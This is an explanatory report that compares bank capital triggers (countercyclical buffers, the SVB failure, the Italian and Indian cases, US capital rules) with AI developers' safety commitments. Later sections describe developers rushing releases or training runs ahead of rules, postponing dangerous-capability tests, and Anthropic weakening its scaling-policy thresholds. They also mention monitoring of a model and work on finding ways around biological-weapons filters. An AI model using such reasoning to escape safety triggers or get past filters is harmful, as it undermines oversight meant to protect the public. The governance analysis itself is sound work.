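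The problem disappears if the new shares are worth exactly as much as the bond at the trigger price, here 1.25 million shares at $8. Nobody then gains or loses when the price crosses the trigger, just as nobody should lose by staying in a fund with an accurate withdrawal fee. But a trigger that causes no losses doesn't deter anyone. Banks held extra capital to stay clear of prompt corrective action because its penalties were unpleasant. Most banks that have issued convertible bonds tied them to the capital ratio instead of the share price, which avoids the feedback but brings back the delay.

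### What AI developers could rush

The best-documented rush in AI was to buy chips. In August 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter American export controls. Many were A800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits set in 2022. By the time the US government extended the controls to the A800 that October, companies expecting the change had already rushed to make some of the purchases it was meant to prevent.

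Developers could bring forward a release in the same way, especially if a law is more lenient toward models already on the market. The EU's AI Act began imposing duties on providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2025, but gave providers of models already on the market until August 2, 2027 to comply. A developer with a nearly finished model in July 2025 could therefore gain two years to comply by releasing it immediately. OpenAI does not seem to have rushed to qualify for the exemption, since it released GPT-5 on August 7, five days too late. But it had little reason to rush, because the European Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2026. A stricter law with the same exemption would better test whether developers rush releases.

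These predictions are based on developers' incentives, not on a record of what they have done. Developers are most likely to rush when a rule is burdensome, its starting date is known and acting before that date exempts them permanently. The state laws that take effect in January 2027 give them little reason to rush. Duties such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents continue after a model's release, so releasing a model in December 2026 would not exempt its developer.

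A rule that restricted training runs above a compute threshold would be a stronger case. In the earlier example, 10²⁶ operations took ten thousand chips about 116 days. A developer with four months' notice could finish the run before the rule applied. One with two months' notice could do so with twice as many chips, if the larger cluster worked as efficiently. A developer who rushed would have less time to test the model during training.

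Developers can also postpone tests. A company that would have to add expensive safeguards after a bad result has a reason to schedule the test after a release or wait for the next periodic report. This incentive is much weaker when safeguards apply until the developer can rule out the danger, as with OpenAI's extra monitoring of Astra in August, because the safeguards stay in place if the test isn't done.

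Most rushes by AI developers to act before a trigger would be races against a date. They would lack the feedback that made the run on the fund so fast, because one developer's early release does not usually push another across its own threshold. An agreement to stop all frontier training once any model reached a given capability would be different. Each developer would want to be as far ahead as possible when the pause began, and would expect its rivals to want the same. They would all speed up, and the capability would arrive sooner.

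A threshold based on forecasts could also have the same problem as the convertible bond. Anthropic's research threshold is met when the company expects progress at double the usual pace. Suppose that meeting it required a slowdown to 1.8 times the usual pace. A company that expected to slow down would then forecast 1.8 and conclude that it had not met the threshold, but without the slowdown it would forecast 2 and conclude that it had. The present policy avoids this because meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to slow down. A stricter version would have to use a forecast of how fast progress would be if the company took no action.

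## Why regulators with discretion often did not act

People rush to get ahead of a trigger only if they expect it to take effect. Banks had less reason to expect this with the countercyclical buffer, because officials can leave the rate at zero whatever rate the formula gives. The 33 countries that Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer surveyed all started from much the same international guidance, but by the end of 2019 eight had announced rates of 2 percent or more and 18 had never raised the rate above zero.

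### How officials set the rate

European authorities usually review the buffer every quarter. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Countercyclical Capital Buffer* page lists four announcements a year from 2016 to 2018. RegAlert's *Capital & Prudential regulation in Belgium* includes the Belgian central bank's decision to set the rate at 1.25 percent for the fourth quarter of 2026.

Staff calculate the credit-to-GDP gap and the rate the formula gives, then look at other indicators, such as house prices and household borrowing. A board or committee votes on the rate, or a minister decides it. In Germany, for example, the central bank does the analysis, a committee can recommend a rate, and the bank regulator sets it. For countries under the euro area's common system of bank supervision, the European Central Bank reviews the result and can propose a higher rate.

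Statistics on credit and GDP are often six to twelve months old when officials use them, according to Döme and Sigmund, and banks then get up to 12 months' notice of an increase. The requirement may therefore take effect up to two years after the lending that prompted it. Germany announced a rate of 0.25 percent in the second quarter of 2019 and cancelled it in March 2020, before banks had to comply.

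### What the decisions depended on

Döme and Sigmund tested whether authorities followed the formula, using quarterly decisions in 29 European countries from 2015 to 2023. If authorities had followed it, their actual rate would have risen by about 1 percentage point for each point the formula suggested. Döme and Sigmund estimated a change of −0.03 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

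Döme and Sigmund also tested the indicators that the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, recommended in 2014. These include property prices, loan growth, the current account and bank leverage. They conclude that these indicators don't explain buffer rates either, but their results suggest one exception, household loan growth. When they compare countries with each other, and not just each country with its own past, loan growth that was 10 percentage points faster over two years went with a buffer rate 0.25 to 0.4 points higher. These comparisons cover only about 20 countries.

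Two other factors had larger effects. Countries with a policy of keeping the buffer above zero in normal times had rates about 0.9 to 1 point higher than the rest, partly by definition, since such a policy usually means a positive rate. Rates were also 0.4 to 0.6 points higher where banks did not help pay for their own supervision. Döme and Sigmund suggest that banks may have undue influence over supervisors they fund, or that these supervisors may have too little money. That is plausible, but only seven countries fund supervision without contributions from banks, and two of them, Sweden and the Czech Republic, also had a policy of positive rates, so a few countries' general preference for high buffers could produce the same result.

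Edge and Liang (2020), in *Financial Stability Governance and Basel III Macroprudential Capital Buffers*, looked at who makes the decision. Many countries have a financial stability committee, which brings together the central bank, bank regulators and usually the finance ministry. Of the 58 countries in their data, 12 had a committee before the financial crisis and 47 had one in 2017. Only 13 of these 47 committees were strong, meaning they had a legal basis, a chair, a voting process and some power to act, even if they could only require an agency to follow their advice or explain why it did not.

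Using data on 54 countries from 2015 to 2019, Edge and Liang estimated the chance that a country would have a buffer above zero, with other conditions at their average:

| Arrangement | Chance of a positive buffer |
|---|---|
| Strongest committees | 21% |
| Committees of middling strength | 15% |
| Weakest committees | 7% |
| A committee or the finance ministry sets the rate | 45–50% |
| The central bank sets the rate | 14–18% |
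| A separate bank regulator sets the rate | 13% |

Larger committees, where more agencies have to agree, were also less likely to use the buffer. A strong committee of two agencies had a 50 percent chance of using it, compared with 12 percent for a strong committee of five.

The credit-to-GDP gap had no significant effect on the chance of a positive buffer, but credit growth did. If credit grew unusually fast for two years (one standard deviation above average in each), the chance rose from 21 to 50 percent with the strongest committees and from 7 to 18 percent with the weakest. Edge and Liang take this as a sign that strong committees respond more to risk. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they assume that credit growth has the same effect on the odds in every country, so a country that starts closer to 50 percent automatically gains more percentage points.

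The figure of 45 to 50 percent is also uncertain, because a committee or ministry set the rate in only six countries. Edge and Liang still found an effect of strong committees after adjusting for the cost of the 2008 crisis, which might have led badly hit countries to want both strong committees and high buffers. The published version, *Financial Stability Committees and the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer* (2022), keeps the main findings on governance, credit growth and the gap.

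### Zero in the United States

The Federal Reserve has never raised its buffer above zero. Under its framework, it does so only when risks to financial stability are "meaningfully above normal". The Fed considers asset prices, household and business debt, borrowing by banks and other financial firms, and these firms' reliance on funding that could disappear quickly, but it has no formula for combining these into a buffer rate.

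Randal Quarles, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reviewed the evidence in a March 2019 speech (*Frameworks for the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*). Business debt was historically high relative to the economy, and the riskiest kinds had grown most. Asset prices had been near the top of their usual range but had eased somewhat. But household debt had fallen substantially relative to GDP over the previous decade, and banks had far more capital than before the crisis. Quarles concluded that overall risk was within its normal range.

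Another governor, Lael Brainard, disagreed. The Federal Reserve's *Board Votes 2019* (2019) shows one vote on the buffer that year, on March 5, when the board voted four to one to keep the rate at zero. Brainard also voted against eight other regulatory measures in 2019, so the buffer was part of a wider dispute about how strict the Fed should be.

The two governors read the framework differently. Quarles thought high permanent capital requirements implied a high bar for using the buffer. Brainard thought the Fed's rule pointed to raising it when vulnerabilities were only beginning to emerge, according to American Banker's *Big-bank capital buffer has advantages in current market*. She argued that markets are most confident when risk is highest, so banks will not build enough capital in good times unless regulators require it. In July 2019 she cited record levels of risky corporate debt and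 the low interest premium companies paid on it, according to regreport.info's *Growing ‘financial imbalances’ call out for more rigorous use of stress tests* (2019).

Raising the buffer could also do harm. American Banker's *Would raising capital requirements for a rainy day hasten one?* explains that markets would take an increase as a sign that the Fed considered risks elevated, which might set off the instability the buffer was meant to guard against. The problem is worse if a central bank normally keeps the rate at zero, because any increase then attracts attention.

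Another drawback of the American approach, Quarles acknowledged, was that much of the time there would be no buffer to reduce if conditions suddenly got worse. Conditions did get worse a year later, when the pandemic arrived. In December 2020, the Fed voted again to keep the buffer at zero (Federal Reserve, 2020).

The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) divides each large bank's requirement into a minimum, a buffer based on stress tests, and a surcharge for the most systemically important banks. For JPMorgan Chase these are 4.5, 2.5 and 4.5 percent, or 11.5 percent in total. American requirements are not low, but they still include nothing for the countercyclical buffer, so none of this capital is set aside for the Fed to release in a downturn. The proposals that US regulators published in March 2026 would keep that buffer in the rules for the largest banks, according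 to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

### Inaction bias or a bad indicator?

Inaction bias is one explanation for why regulators kept buffer rates at zero. As an invented example, suppose a buffer costs the economy €1 billion a year in more expensive credit and would save €40 billion in a crisis. If the chance of a crisis is 4 percent a year, the buffer saves €1.6 billion a year on average and is worth having. But an official who serves for three years has an 88 percent chance of leaving before any crisis begins, after three years of complaints from banks and with no visible benefit to point to. Even if a crisis comes, nobody can see how much worse it would have been without the buffer.

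The other explanation is that officials sensibly distrusted the formula. The boom before 2008 had left trends high, so many countries had negative gaps from 2015 to 2019. In Döme and Sigmund's data, the formula's rate was zero in at least three-quarters of observations and averaged 0.16 percent, while the rate authorities chose averaged 0.30 percent. European regulators as a group therefore ignored the formula mostly by setting higher buffers than it suggested. Similarly, in Edge and Liang's wider sample, the gap averaged −7.9 points in countries that used the buffer and −6.3 in those that did not.

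This is strong evidence that officials did not mostly use their discretion to escape a strict rule. In these years the formula usually gave reluctant officials an excuse to wait, as Schüler had feared.

But distrust of the formula doesn't explain why a committee's strength and size mattered. If officials were only setting aside a noisy indicator in favor of better evidence, countries with similar credit growth should have made similar decisions, however they organized their committees. The findings on governance suggest that inertia and poor coordination also kept buffers low, although Edge and Liang do not judge whether the countries that acted were right to.

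Both explanations are probably correct. Distrust explains why the formula seldom decided the rate, and inertia helps explain why some authorities put nothing in its place. The two are hard to tell apart in any single country. The Fed's zero rate in 2019 could have been a reasonable reading of mixed evidence, and the recession that followed is not evidence against this, because the pandemic caused it.

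### The releases of March 2020

No credit indicator could have predicted the pandemic, but a buffer was still useful to the countries that had one. In March 2020, almost all European authorities with a positive buffer rate cut it or cancelled planned increases.

Releasing the countercyclical buffer can help a bank keep lending after losses. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets and €10.2 billion of capital, and must hold capital equal to 10 percent of those assets, including 1 point for the buffer. Losses of €500 million reduce its capital to €9.7 billion, or 9.7 percent. If the requirement stays the same, the bank faces limits on its dividends unless it raises capital or cuts its risk-weighted assets by €3 billion, which could mean refusing loans to sound businesses. If the authority releases the buffer, the requirement drops to 9 percent. The bank then has €700 million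 more capital than it needs, enough to support almost €8 billion of new business loans weighted at 100 percent.

The bank could also pay the €700 million to its shareholders, and then the release would not help borrowers. Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer report that Britain, the Czech Republic, Iceland, Ireland and Norway, when they made their cuts, also required or recommended that banks limit dividends. Slovakia delayed its cut until the major local banks had decided on their dividends.

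Döme and Sigmund cite evidence that banks are more willing to keep lending in a severe shock when authorities explicitly release a requirement than when banks have to draw on a buffer that is still in force. Banks hesitate to draw on such a buffer because they don't know how supervisors and investors will react. The size of the effect in 2020 is hard to establish because governments were also guaranteeing loans and central banks were lending cheaply. Many countries had little or nothing to release, which limited how much the buffer could support lending overall.

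### A positive rate in normal times

Some authorities have responded by adopting a positive neutral rate, which keeps the buffer above zero even when credit is growing normally. They can then release the buffer in any severe shock, whether or not a credit boom came first.

Britain adopted the idea before the pandemic and set a rate of 1 percent for normal conditions. It offset part of the increase by reducing other capital requirements, so officials could now release some capital that banks previously had to hold permanently. Quarles praised this flexibility in the same speech in which he defended the American rate of zero.

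Döme and Sigmund count nine countries with a positive neutral rate by the end of 2023: the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Britain, which is not in their data, makes ten. The count depends on the definition. In 2020, Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer put only Britain, the Czech Republic and Lithuania in this group, and described Denmark, Ireland and Norway as countries that raise the buffer early, but only once they see that risks may be building. Estonia adopted the approach in 2022 and the Netherlands in 2023, and in November 2024 the Basel Committee reported that a growing number of jurisdictions were using it, according to Mondo Visione's *Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report* (2024).

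When the normal rate is zero, officials have to impose a cost in good times, when few people see the need. A positive neutral rate, such as 1 percent, keeps the protection in place until they decide to remove it. They will mostly face that decision in a crisis, when banks and borrowers both want relief and the benefit is immediate. The speed of the releases in March 2020 suggests that officials find removing the protection much easier than raising the rate in a boom.

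OpenAI's monitoring of Astra in August 2026 had a similar default, because it applied for as long as the company could not rule out the danger. But pressure to release a bank buffer is strongest in a downturn, when a release is most likely to be right. An AI developer has a commercial reason to remove costly safeguards at any time, whether or not it is safe to do so.

The new approach also has a cost in every normal year, because banks must hold the extra capital unless regulators reduce another requirement. Döme and Sigmund say researchers still need to weigh these costs against the benefits.

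It still relies on officials to raise the rate from 1 percent toward 2.5 if a dangerous credit boom develops, and they have the same reasons to wait as before. After a release, they must also decide when to restore the normal rate. A published target makes a long delay easier to notice, but banks can often argue that the recovery is still too weak.

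## How governments and industry have relaxed financial triggers

Officials who set the countercyclical buffer could avoid an unwelcome increase by leaving the rate at zero, but to avoid a mandatory restriction they have to change the rule or how it is applied. Suppose a rule restricts any bank whose capital ratio is below 5 percent, and a large bank is at 4.8. The government can lower the threshold to 4 percent, redefine the ratio so that the same bank reports 5.3, grant the bank an exception, or pressure or replace the supervisor who applies the rule. Governments and regulators have used all four methods since 2017, and they usually had at least one good argument for doing so.

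### Moving the threshold: the US law of 2018

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter rules on every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets. Mid-sized banks complained that they posed much less danger than Wall Street firms. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked the Senate to raise the threshold. Barney Frank, one of the two legislators the act is named after, was by then a director of Signature Bank and also thought $50 billion was too low.

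Congress raised the threshold in May 2018, with votes from both parties. According to the Congressional Research Service, the law exempted banks with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from the stricter rules and let the Federal Reserve decide which of them to apply to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into four categories. Banks in the lowest category no longer had to run their own stress tests, which project a bank's losses in a hypothetical recession, and the Fed tested them every two years instead of every year.

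Some increase was reasonable, because as prices and incomes rise, a threshold fixed in dollars covers banks that are smaller relative to the economy. US GDP in current dollars grew by about 37 percent between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold that kept pace would have reached about $69 billion. Congress raised the threshold well above that, so most of the change was a decision to regulate mid-sized banks less strictly.

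Silicon Valley Bank had about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019, above the old threshold and below the new one. A year later it had about $115 billion, but the Fed used a four-quarter average, so the bank entered the lowest category only in mid-2021. Its first Fed stress test would have come in 2024, the year after it failed. Averaging makes an indicator harder to game, but here it also delayed the trigger for a fast-growing bank.

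### How much the 2018 law mattered

Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, published in April 2023. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from the review say that the 2019 rules and a shift in supervisory policy lowered standards, increased complexity and made supervision less assertive. In a passage quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that stricter rules "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would likely have made the bank more resilient.

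One of the older rules required large banks to hold enough liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals under stress. The review estimated that Silicon Valley Bank would have been about 9 percent short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. If the rule had applied, the December shortfall would have forced the bank to deal with the problem three months earlier. Meeting the requirement would not have stopped the run, because depositors withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day, together most of the bank's deposits.

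Critics thought the review gave too much weight to the law. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* pointed instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate increases. Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor who had voted for the 2019 rules, said there was no evidence that capital contributed to the failure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2024). The bank's reported capital ratio was high, but it had left out a $1.8 billion loss on bonds. The run began when the bank sold those bonds and asked investors for new capital.

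Bowman later took over Barr's position and hired a consulting firm, Starling, to examine the failure again because, according to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, Fed staff had carried out the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. She announced the first findings in September 2026. Once (2026) reports in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that Starling concluded supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's vulnerabilities by March 2022. Examiners believed it was safer for them personally to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Bowman said that the 2018 law's mandate to tailor the rules to different banks had not caused the delays. A second Starling report found that the division of power between the Fed's board and its regional banks had also weakened supervision, according to 证券时报's *美联储重大宣布，华尔街迎“利好”*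 (2026).

Starling's and Barr's conclusions are mostly compatible. Examiners may have hesitated for reasons unrelated to the law, while the law still allowed the bank to hold fewer liquid assets and postpone its first stress test. The two conclusions conflict over whether the policy change made examiners less assertive. Outsiders can't yet check Starling's evidence on that point because the Fed has not released the full report. The first findings were also largely an assessment of three earlier government reviews, according to *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026).

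Both reviews came from people with a stake in the conclusions. Barr had helped draft Dodd-Frank at the Treasury. In a June letter to Bowman, members of the Senate Banking Committee (2026) questioned Starling's ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 rules. Bowman defended Quarles by noting that he stepped down as vice chair in October 2021, before the bank's weaknesses were most apparent. His departure is a good defense against a charge of poor supervision in 2022, but the complaint about Quarles concerns rules he changed before he left.

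### Redefining the indicator: leverage relief in 2020

The largest American banks must also meet a supplementary leverage ratio, which divides Tier 1 capital by all assets plus exposures that do not appear on the balance sheet. In 2020 the eight most systemically important banks needed a ratio of 5 percent to avoid limits on dividends and bonuses.

When the pandemic began, the Fed bought government bonds on a huge scale, and people and companies put more cash in banks. This left banks with far more reserves, their deposits at the Fed. Suppose a bank has $55 billion of Tier 1 capital and $1,000 billion of exposures, which gives it a ratio of 5.5 percent. If customers deposit another $150 billion and the bank leaves it at the Fed, the ratio falls to 4.8 percent, although the bank has made no new loans and taken almost no extra risk.

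Regulators responded in April and May 2020 by temporarily excluding reserves and Treasury bonds from the calculation. If the bank in the example has $250 billion of these, its exposures fall to $900 billion and its ratio rises to 6.1 percent, even though its capital has not changed.

The case for this relief was strong. Banks had not chosen to create the extra reserves, and a bank near the limit might have turned away deposits or stopped trading Treasuries when that market was already under strain. Countries with a countercyclical buffer could release it that spring, but the leverage ratio had no such provision, so regulators changed the definition instead. Excluding reserves was easier to justify than excluding Treasuries, which lose value when interest rates rise.

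### The relief that expired on schedule

Regulators had set the relief to end on March 31, 2021. Banks lobbied for an extension, warning that they might otherwise have to turn away deposits, while Senators Elizabeth Warren and Sherrod Brown urged the regulators not to grant one. On March 19 the Fed announced that the relief would end as planned, and the old definition returned.

The expiry date probably did much to protect the rule. As with a positive neutral rate for the countercyclical buffer, the stricter rule was the default, and anyone who wanted the relief to continue had to persuade regulators to act. The senators' opposition made an extension politically harder, and the economic recovery had weakened the emergency argument for one. It is impossible to say how much each of these mattered. But if the relief had had no end date, the senators would have had to persuade regulators to impose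 a burden on banks, which is usually harder than opposing an extension.

### Granting an exception: Italy in 2017

Since January 2016, EU rules have required a failing bank's shareholders and creditors to absorb losses equal to at least 8 percent of its liabilities and capital before a government can normally contribute to its rescue. The requirement was meant to end bailouts, but within 18 months Italy had spent public money on three banks.

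The rules contain an exception for a solvent bank that needs capital as a precaution against a severe downturn. The aid must be temporary and must not cover losses the bank has already made or is likely to make soon. Monte dei Paschi di Siena was the only one of 51 banks whose capital fell below zero in the harshest scenario of the EU's 2016 stress test, and in December 2016 it failed to raise €5 billion from private investors. The European Commission still accepted that the bank was solvent, and in July 2017 it approved a state contribution of €5.4 billion. Shareholders and junior bondholders contributed €4.3 billion.

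Two smaller banks in the Veneto region, Banca Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca, could not use this exception because they had not found the private money the Commission wanted them to raise first. On June 23, 2017, the European Central Bank declared both failing. The EU's Single Resolution Board then decided that the European procedure was unnecessary, partly because their failure was unlikely to significantly harm financial stability. The banks therefore fell under Italian insolvency law, which did not impose the 8 percent requirement. On June 25, the Commission let Italy spend about €4.8 billion in cash and provide up to €12 billion in guarantees, because it accepted that an unassisted liquidation would seriously damage the regional economy. Intesa Sanpaolo, a large Italian bank, bought the healthy parts for €1.

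The European rules did not apply to the two banks because they were judged too unimportant, yet they were judged important enough to receive billions in aid. The two decisions do not strictly contradict each other, because they applied different legal tests, one for Europe's financial system and one for a region's economy. Together, they let Italy avoid the restriction without breaking it.

Italy had a serious reason to limit bondholders' losses, because banks had sold their own bonds to ordinary customers, many of whom did not understand the risk. When Italy wound up four small banks in November 2015, thousands of these customers lost savings, and one pensioner killed himself. The Veneto rescue still wiped out shareholders and junior bondholders, but it protected senior bondholders and larger depositors. Monte dei Paschi eventually returned to profit, although it needed another €2.5 billion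 in 2022, of which the state paid €1.6 billion.

The rule did hold in Spain that same month. On June 7 the Single Resolution Board wiped out Banco Popular's shareholders and junior bondholders and sold the bank to Santander for €1, and the Spanish government paid nothing. Santander's willingness to take the whole bank made this much easier, while the Italian authorities had found no buyer who would take the Veneto banks without state money.

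### Pressing the decision-maker: India in 2018 and 2019

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, tightened its version of prompt corrective action in April 2017. Besides capital, it used bad loans and repeated annual losses as triggers, much as GAO had recommended to American regulators. By early 2018, 11 of India's 21 state-owned banks were under restrictions that could limit their dividends, new branches and lending.

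The government owned these banks and faced an election in spring 2019. It argued that the restrictions were depriving small businesses of credit and that India's 9 percent minimum capital ratio was stricter than the Basel standard's 8 percent. Viral Acharya, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, replied that weak banks had to stop adding to their losses and that healthier banks were taking over the lending. In October 2018 he warned publicly that governments that undermine a central bank's independence eventually suffer for it in financial markets.

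The government began consultations under a section of the law that lets it give the Reserve Bank orders in the public interest. It did not issue an order, and no previous government had used that power. On November 19 the Reserve Bank's board agreed to have its supervisory committee examine the restrictions. Governor Urjit Patel resigned on December 10, nine months before his term ended, citing personal reasons. The next day the government named Shaktikanta Das, a former senior finance ministry official, to replace him.

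The Reserve Bank released three state banks from the restrictions on January 31, 2019, and two more on February 26. It acknowledged that the first three were still losing money, which was one of its triggers, but reasoned that their capital ratios already reflected the losses. One of those three, Oriental Bank of Commerce, had reported net bad loans of 7.15 percent, above the 6 percent threshold. This figure subtracts the money a bank has set aside for losses on its bad loans. The government gave the bank new capital, which let it set aside more and brought the figure below 6 percent.

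The timing suggests that political pressure sped up the release, but the evidence is circumstantial. Patel never said publicly that he had resigned over the restrictions, and he and the government were also arguing about bankruptcy rules and the central bank's reserves. The release also had some financial basis, because the government put about 482 billion rupees, or almost $7 billion, into 12 state banks in February 2019, and corrective action is meant to produce new capital. Still, four of the five banks released that winter appear to have been too weak to leave alone. Three soon merged into larger state banks, and the fourth, Bank of Maharashtra, still needed capital. The Reserve Bank continued to apply the rule after the change of governor and kept Central Bank of India under restrictions until September 2022, though it dropped losses as a trigger in a revision announced in November 2021.

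### American capital rules in 2025 and 2026

The recent American changes combine several routes, and they too followed a change of decision-makers. In July 2023, regulators appointed under President Biden proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' required Common Equity Tier 1 capital by 19 percent. Banks and some members of Congress opposed the plan, and the agencies could not agree on a revision. Barr resigned as vice chair in February 2025 to avoid a dispute over whether President Trump could remove him, but stayed on the board. Under Bowman, regulators withdrew the proposal and wrote a much milder one.

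| Change | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary leverage ratio for the eight most systemically important banks | Final, November 2025 | From 5% to between 3.5% and 4.25% for the parent company; from 6% to at most 4% for its bank subsidiaries |
| Simplified leverage ratio for small banks | Final, April 2026 | From 9% to 8% |
| New Basel rules for the largest banks | Proposed, March 2026 | Required Common Equity Tier 1 capital up 1.2% |
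| New risk weights for most other banks | Proposed, March 2026 | Required capital down 6.4% to 7.9%, before a separate change on bond losses |
| Stress tests | Final, September 2026 | Results averaged over two years |

Another proposal would change how regulators calculate the surcharge for systemically important banks. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* estimates that the recent final and proposed rules would together cut required Tier 1 capital by 5.6 to 7.9 percent, depending on the type of bank.

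The best argument for the 2025 change is that the leverage ratio had stopped being a backstop. Before the cut, it was the tightest requirement at five of the eight parent companies and eight of their nine main bank subsidiaries, which discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as Treasury bonds. Bowman had argued that regulators set the ratio using reserve forecasts that were "now far out of line with current levels", according to *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*.

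Barr answered that the change would cut required capital at the bank subsidiaries by $219 billion and do little for the Treasury market. The two sides described the rule so differently because its effect on the parent companies is much smaller. Their required capital falls by less than 2 percent, according to the regulators' figures reprinted in Markets Media's *U.S. Agencies Issue Final Rule to Modify Regulatory Capital*, because other requirements then set the minimum. Those requirements generally keep the parents from paying out the capital their subsidiaries no longer need. A parent can still move that capital out of the insured bank and use it elsewhere. This is harmless if the parent reliably supports its bank in a crisis, which some critics doubt.

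The Fed's board approved the March 2026 proposals six to one. An official estimated that they would reduce Common Equity Tier 1 requirements by $20–21 billion, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Supporters, including the R Street Institute in *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much Needed Update*, expect banks to lend more to small businesses. Barr, the lone dissenter, called the reductions "unnecessary and unwise" and warned of an international race to the bottom.

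*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Barr also cast the only vote against the stress-test changes. Averaging makes a bank's requirement less erratic, which helps the bank plan, but the requirement also takes longer to reflect higher projected losses. If those losses rise from 3 percent of risk-weighted assets to 5 percent, the two-year average is only 4 percent in the first year.

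Regulators corrected real defects, but they could have corrected them differently. The Congressional Research Service points out, for example, that they could have made the leverage ratio a backstop again by raising the risk-based requirements instead of lowering the ratio. Nearly all the large corrections reduced required capital, which suggests that the new regulators also wanted lower requirements. One proposal would tighten the rules by making banks with more than $100 billion in assets count unrealized losses on bonds classified as available for sale when they calculate their capital. Many of these banks can now leave those losses out. The proposal responds directly to Silicon Valley Bank's failure, although most of that bank's bonds were classified as held to maturity, which the proposal does not cover.

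Bowman also wants to adjust the Fed's fixed-dollar thresholds automatically every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She argues that outdated thresholds burden small banks whose relative size and risk have not changed. Indexing would make some later relaxations easier to recognize, because nobody could present a large threshold increase as an adjustment for inflation.

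The Fed scheduled its vote on the final capital rules for December 10, 2026, according to *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (Gayed, 2026). The board cannot reduce the basic leverage ratio below 4 percent, because the Collins Amendment, a provision of Dodd-Frank, prohibits regulators from setting capital requirements below those in place in 2010. The 2018 law similarly requires the simplified ratio for small banks to be between 8 and 10 percent, and regulators have now lowered it to 8. Going below either minimum would require Congress to change the law.

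## What AI developers did when their commitments became costly

Congress has set some capital minimums that bank regulators cannot lower, but an AI developer can rewrite its own policy at any time. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A new version can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it, rather than after a two-year delay like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested. Anthropic's policy was the first of its kind, and its nine versions are the best record of what happens to such commitments as models approach the thresholds.

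### From a promise to pause to a set of plans

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

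| Version | If the required safeguards are not ready | If a rival does without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | No excuse for Anthropic to do the same, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Use interim measures that are just as strong. Failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if the rival poses a serious risk to the world, but must acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act |
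| 3.4, July 2026 | No general duty to wait, and a promise to delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | The strongest safeguards are recommendations for the whole industry |

Anthropic had changed its policy on rivals before the third version. In 2023, it wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own models to be dangerous. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, trace the broader exception for rivals to the second version, from October 2024. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional for 16 months when Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, although many people still thought it was binding.

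Holden Karnofsky, who had written the primer on if-then commitments, led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and said the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That fairly describes the second version but not the first, which allowed looser restrictions only in an emergency and in consultation with governments.

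Williams and Freund note that by separating company plans from industry-wide recommendations, the third version of Anthropic's policy reverses the starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could weaken if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do so too or if it has a clear lead. Its existing protections stayed in place.

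Anthropic added some new duties in return. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report. It will also try to match a competitor's better safeguard when the cost is similar, though it does not promise to delay a model until it has done so. It also publishes a roadmap of dated, nonbinding safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company, by its own assessment, met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early: to become at least as good as its bug bounty participants at finding ways around its biological weapons filters.

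### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

Three of the revisions came shortly before or after a model made the old wording inconvenient.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the tests for each danger level before training models at the level below. It dropped this promise on March 31, 2025, and released Claude Opus 4, its first model with the next level of protections, on May 22. Anthropic explained that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into levels. It committed instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

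On May 14, eight days before that release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around the filters.

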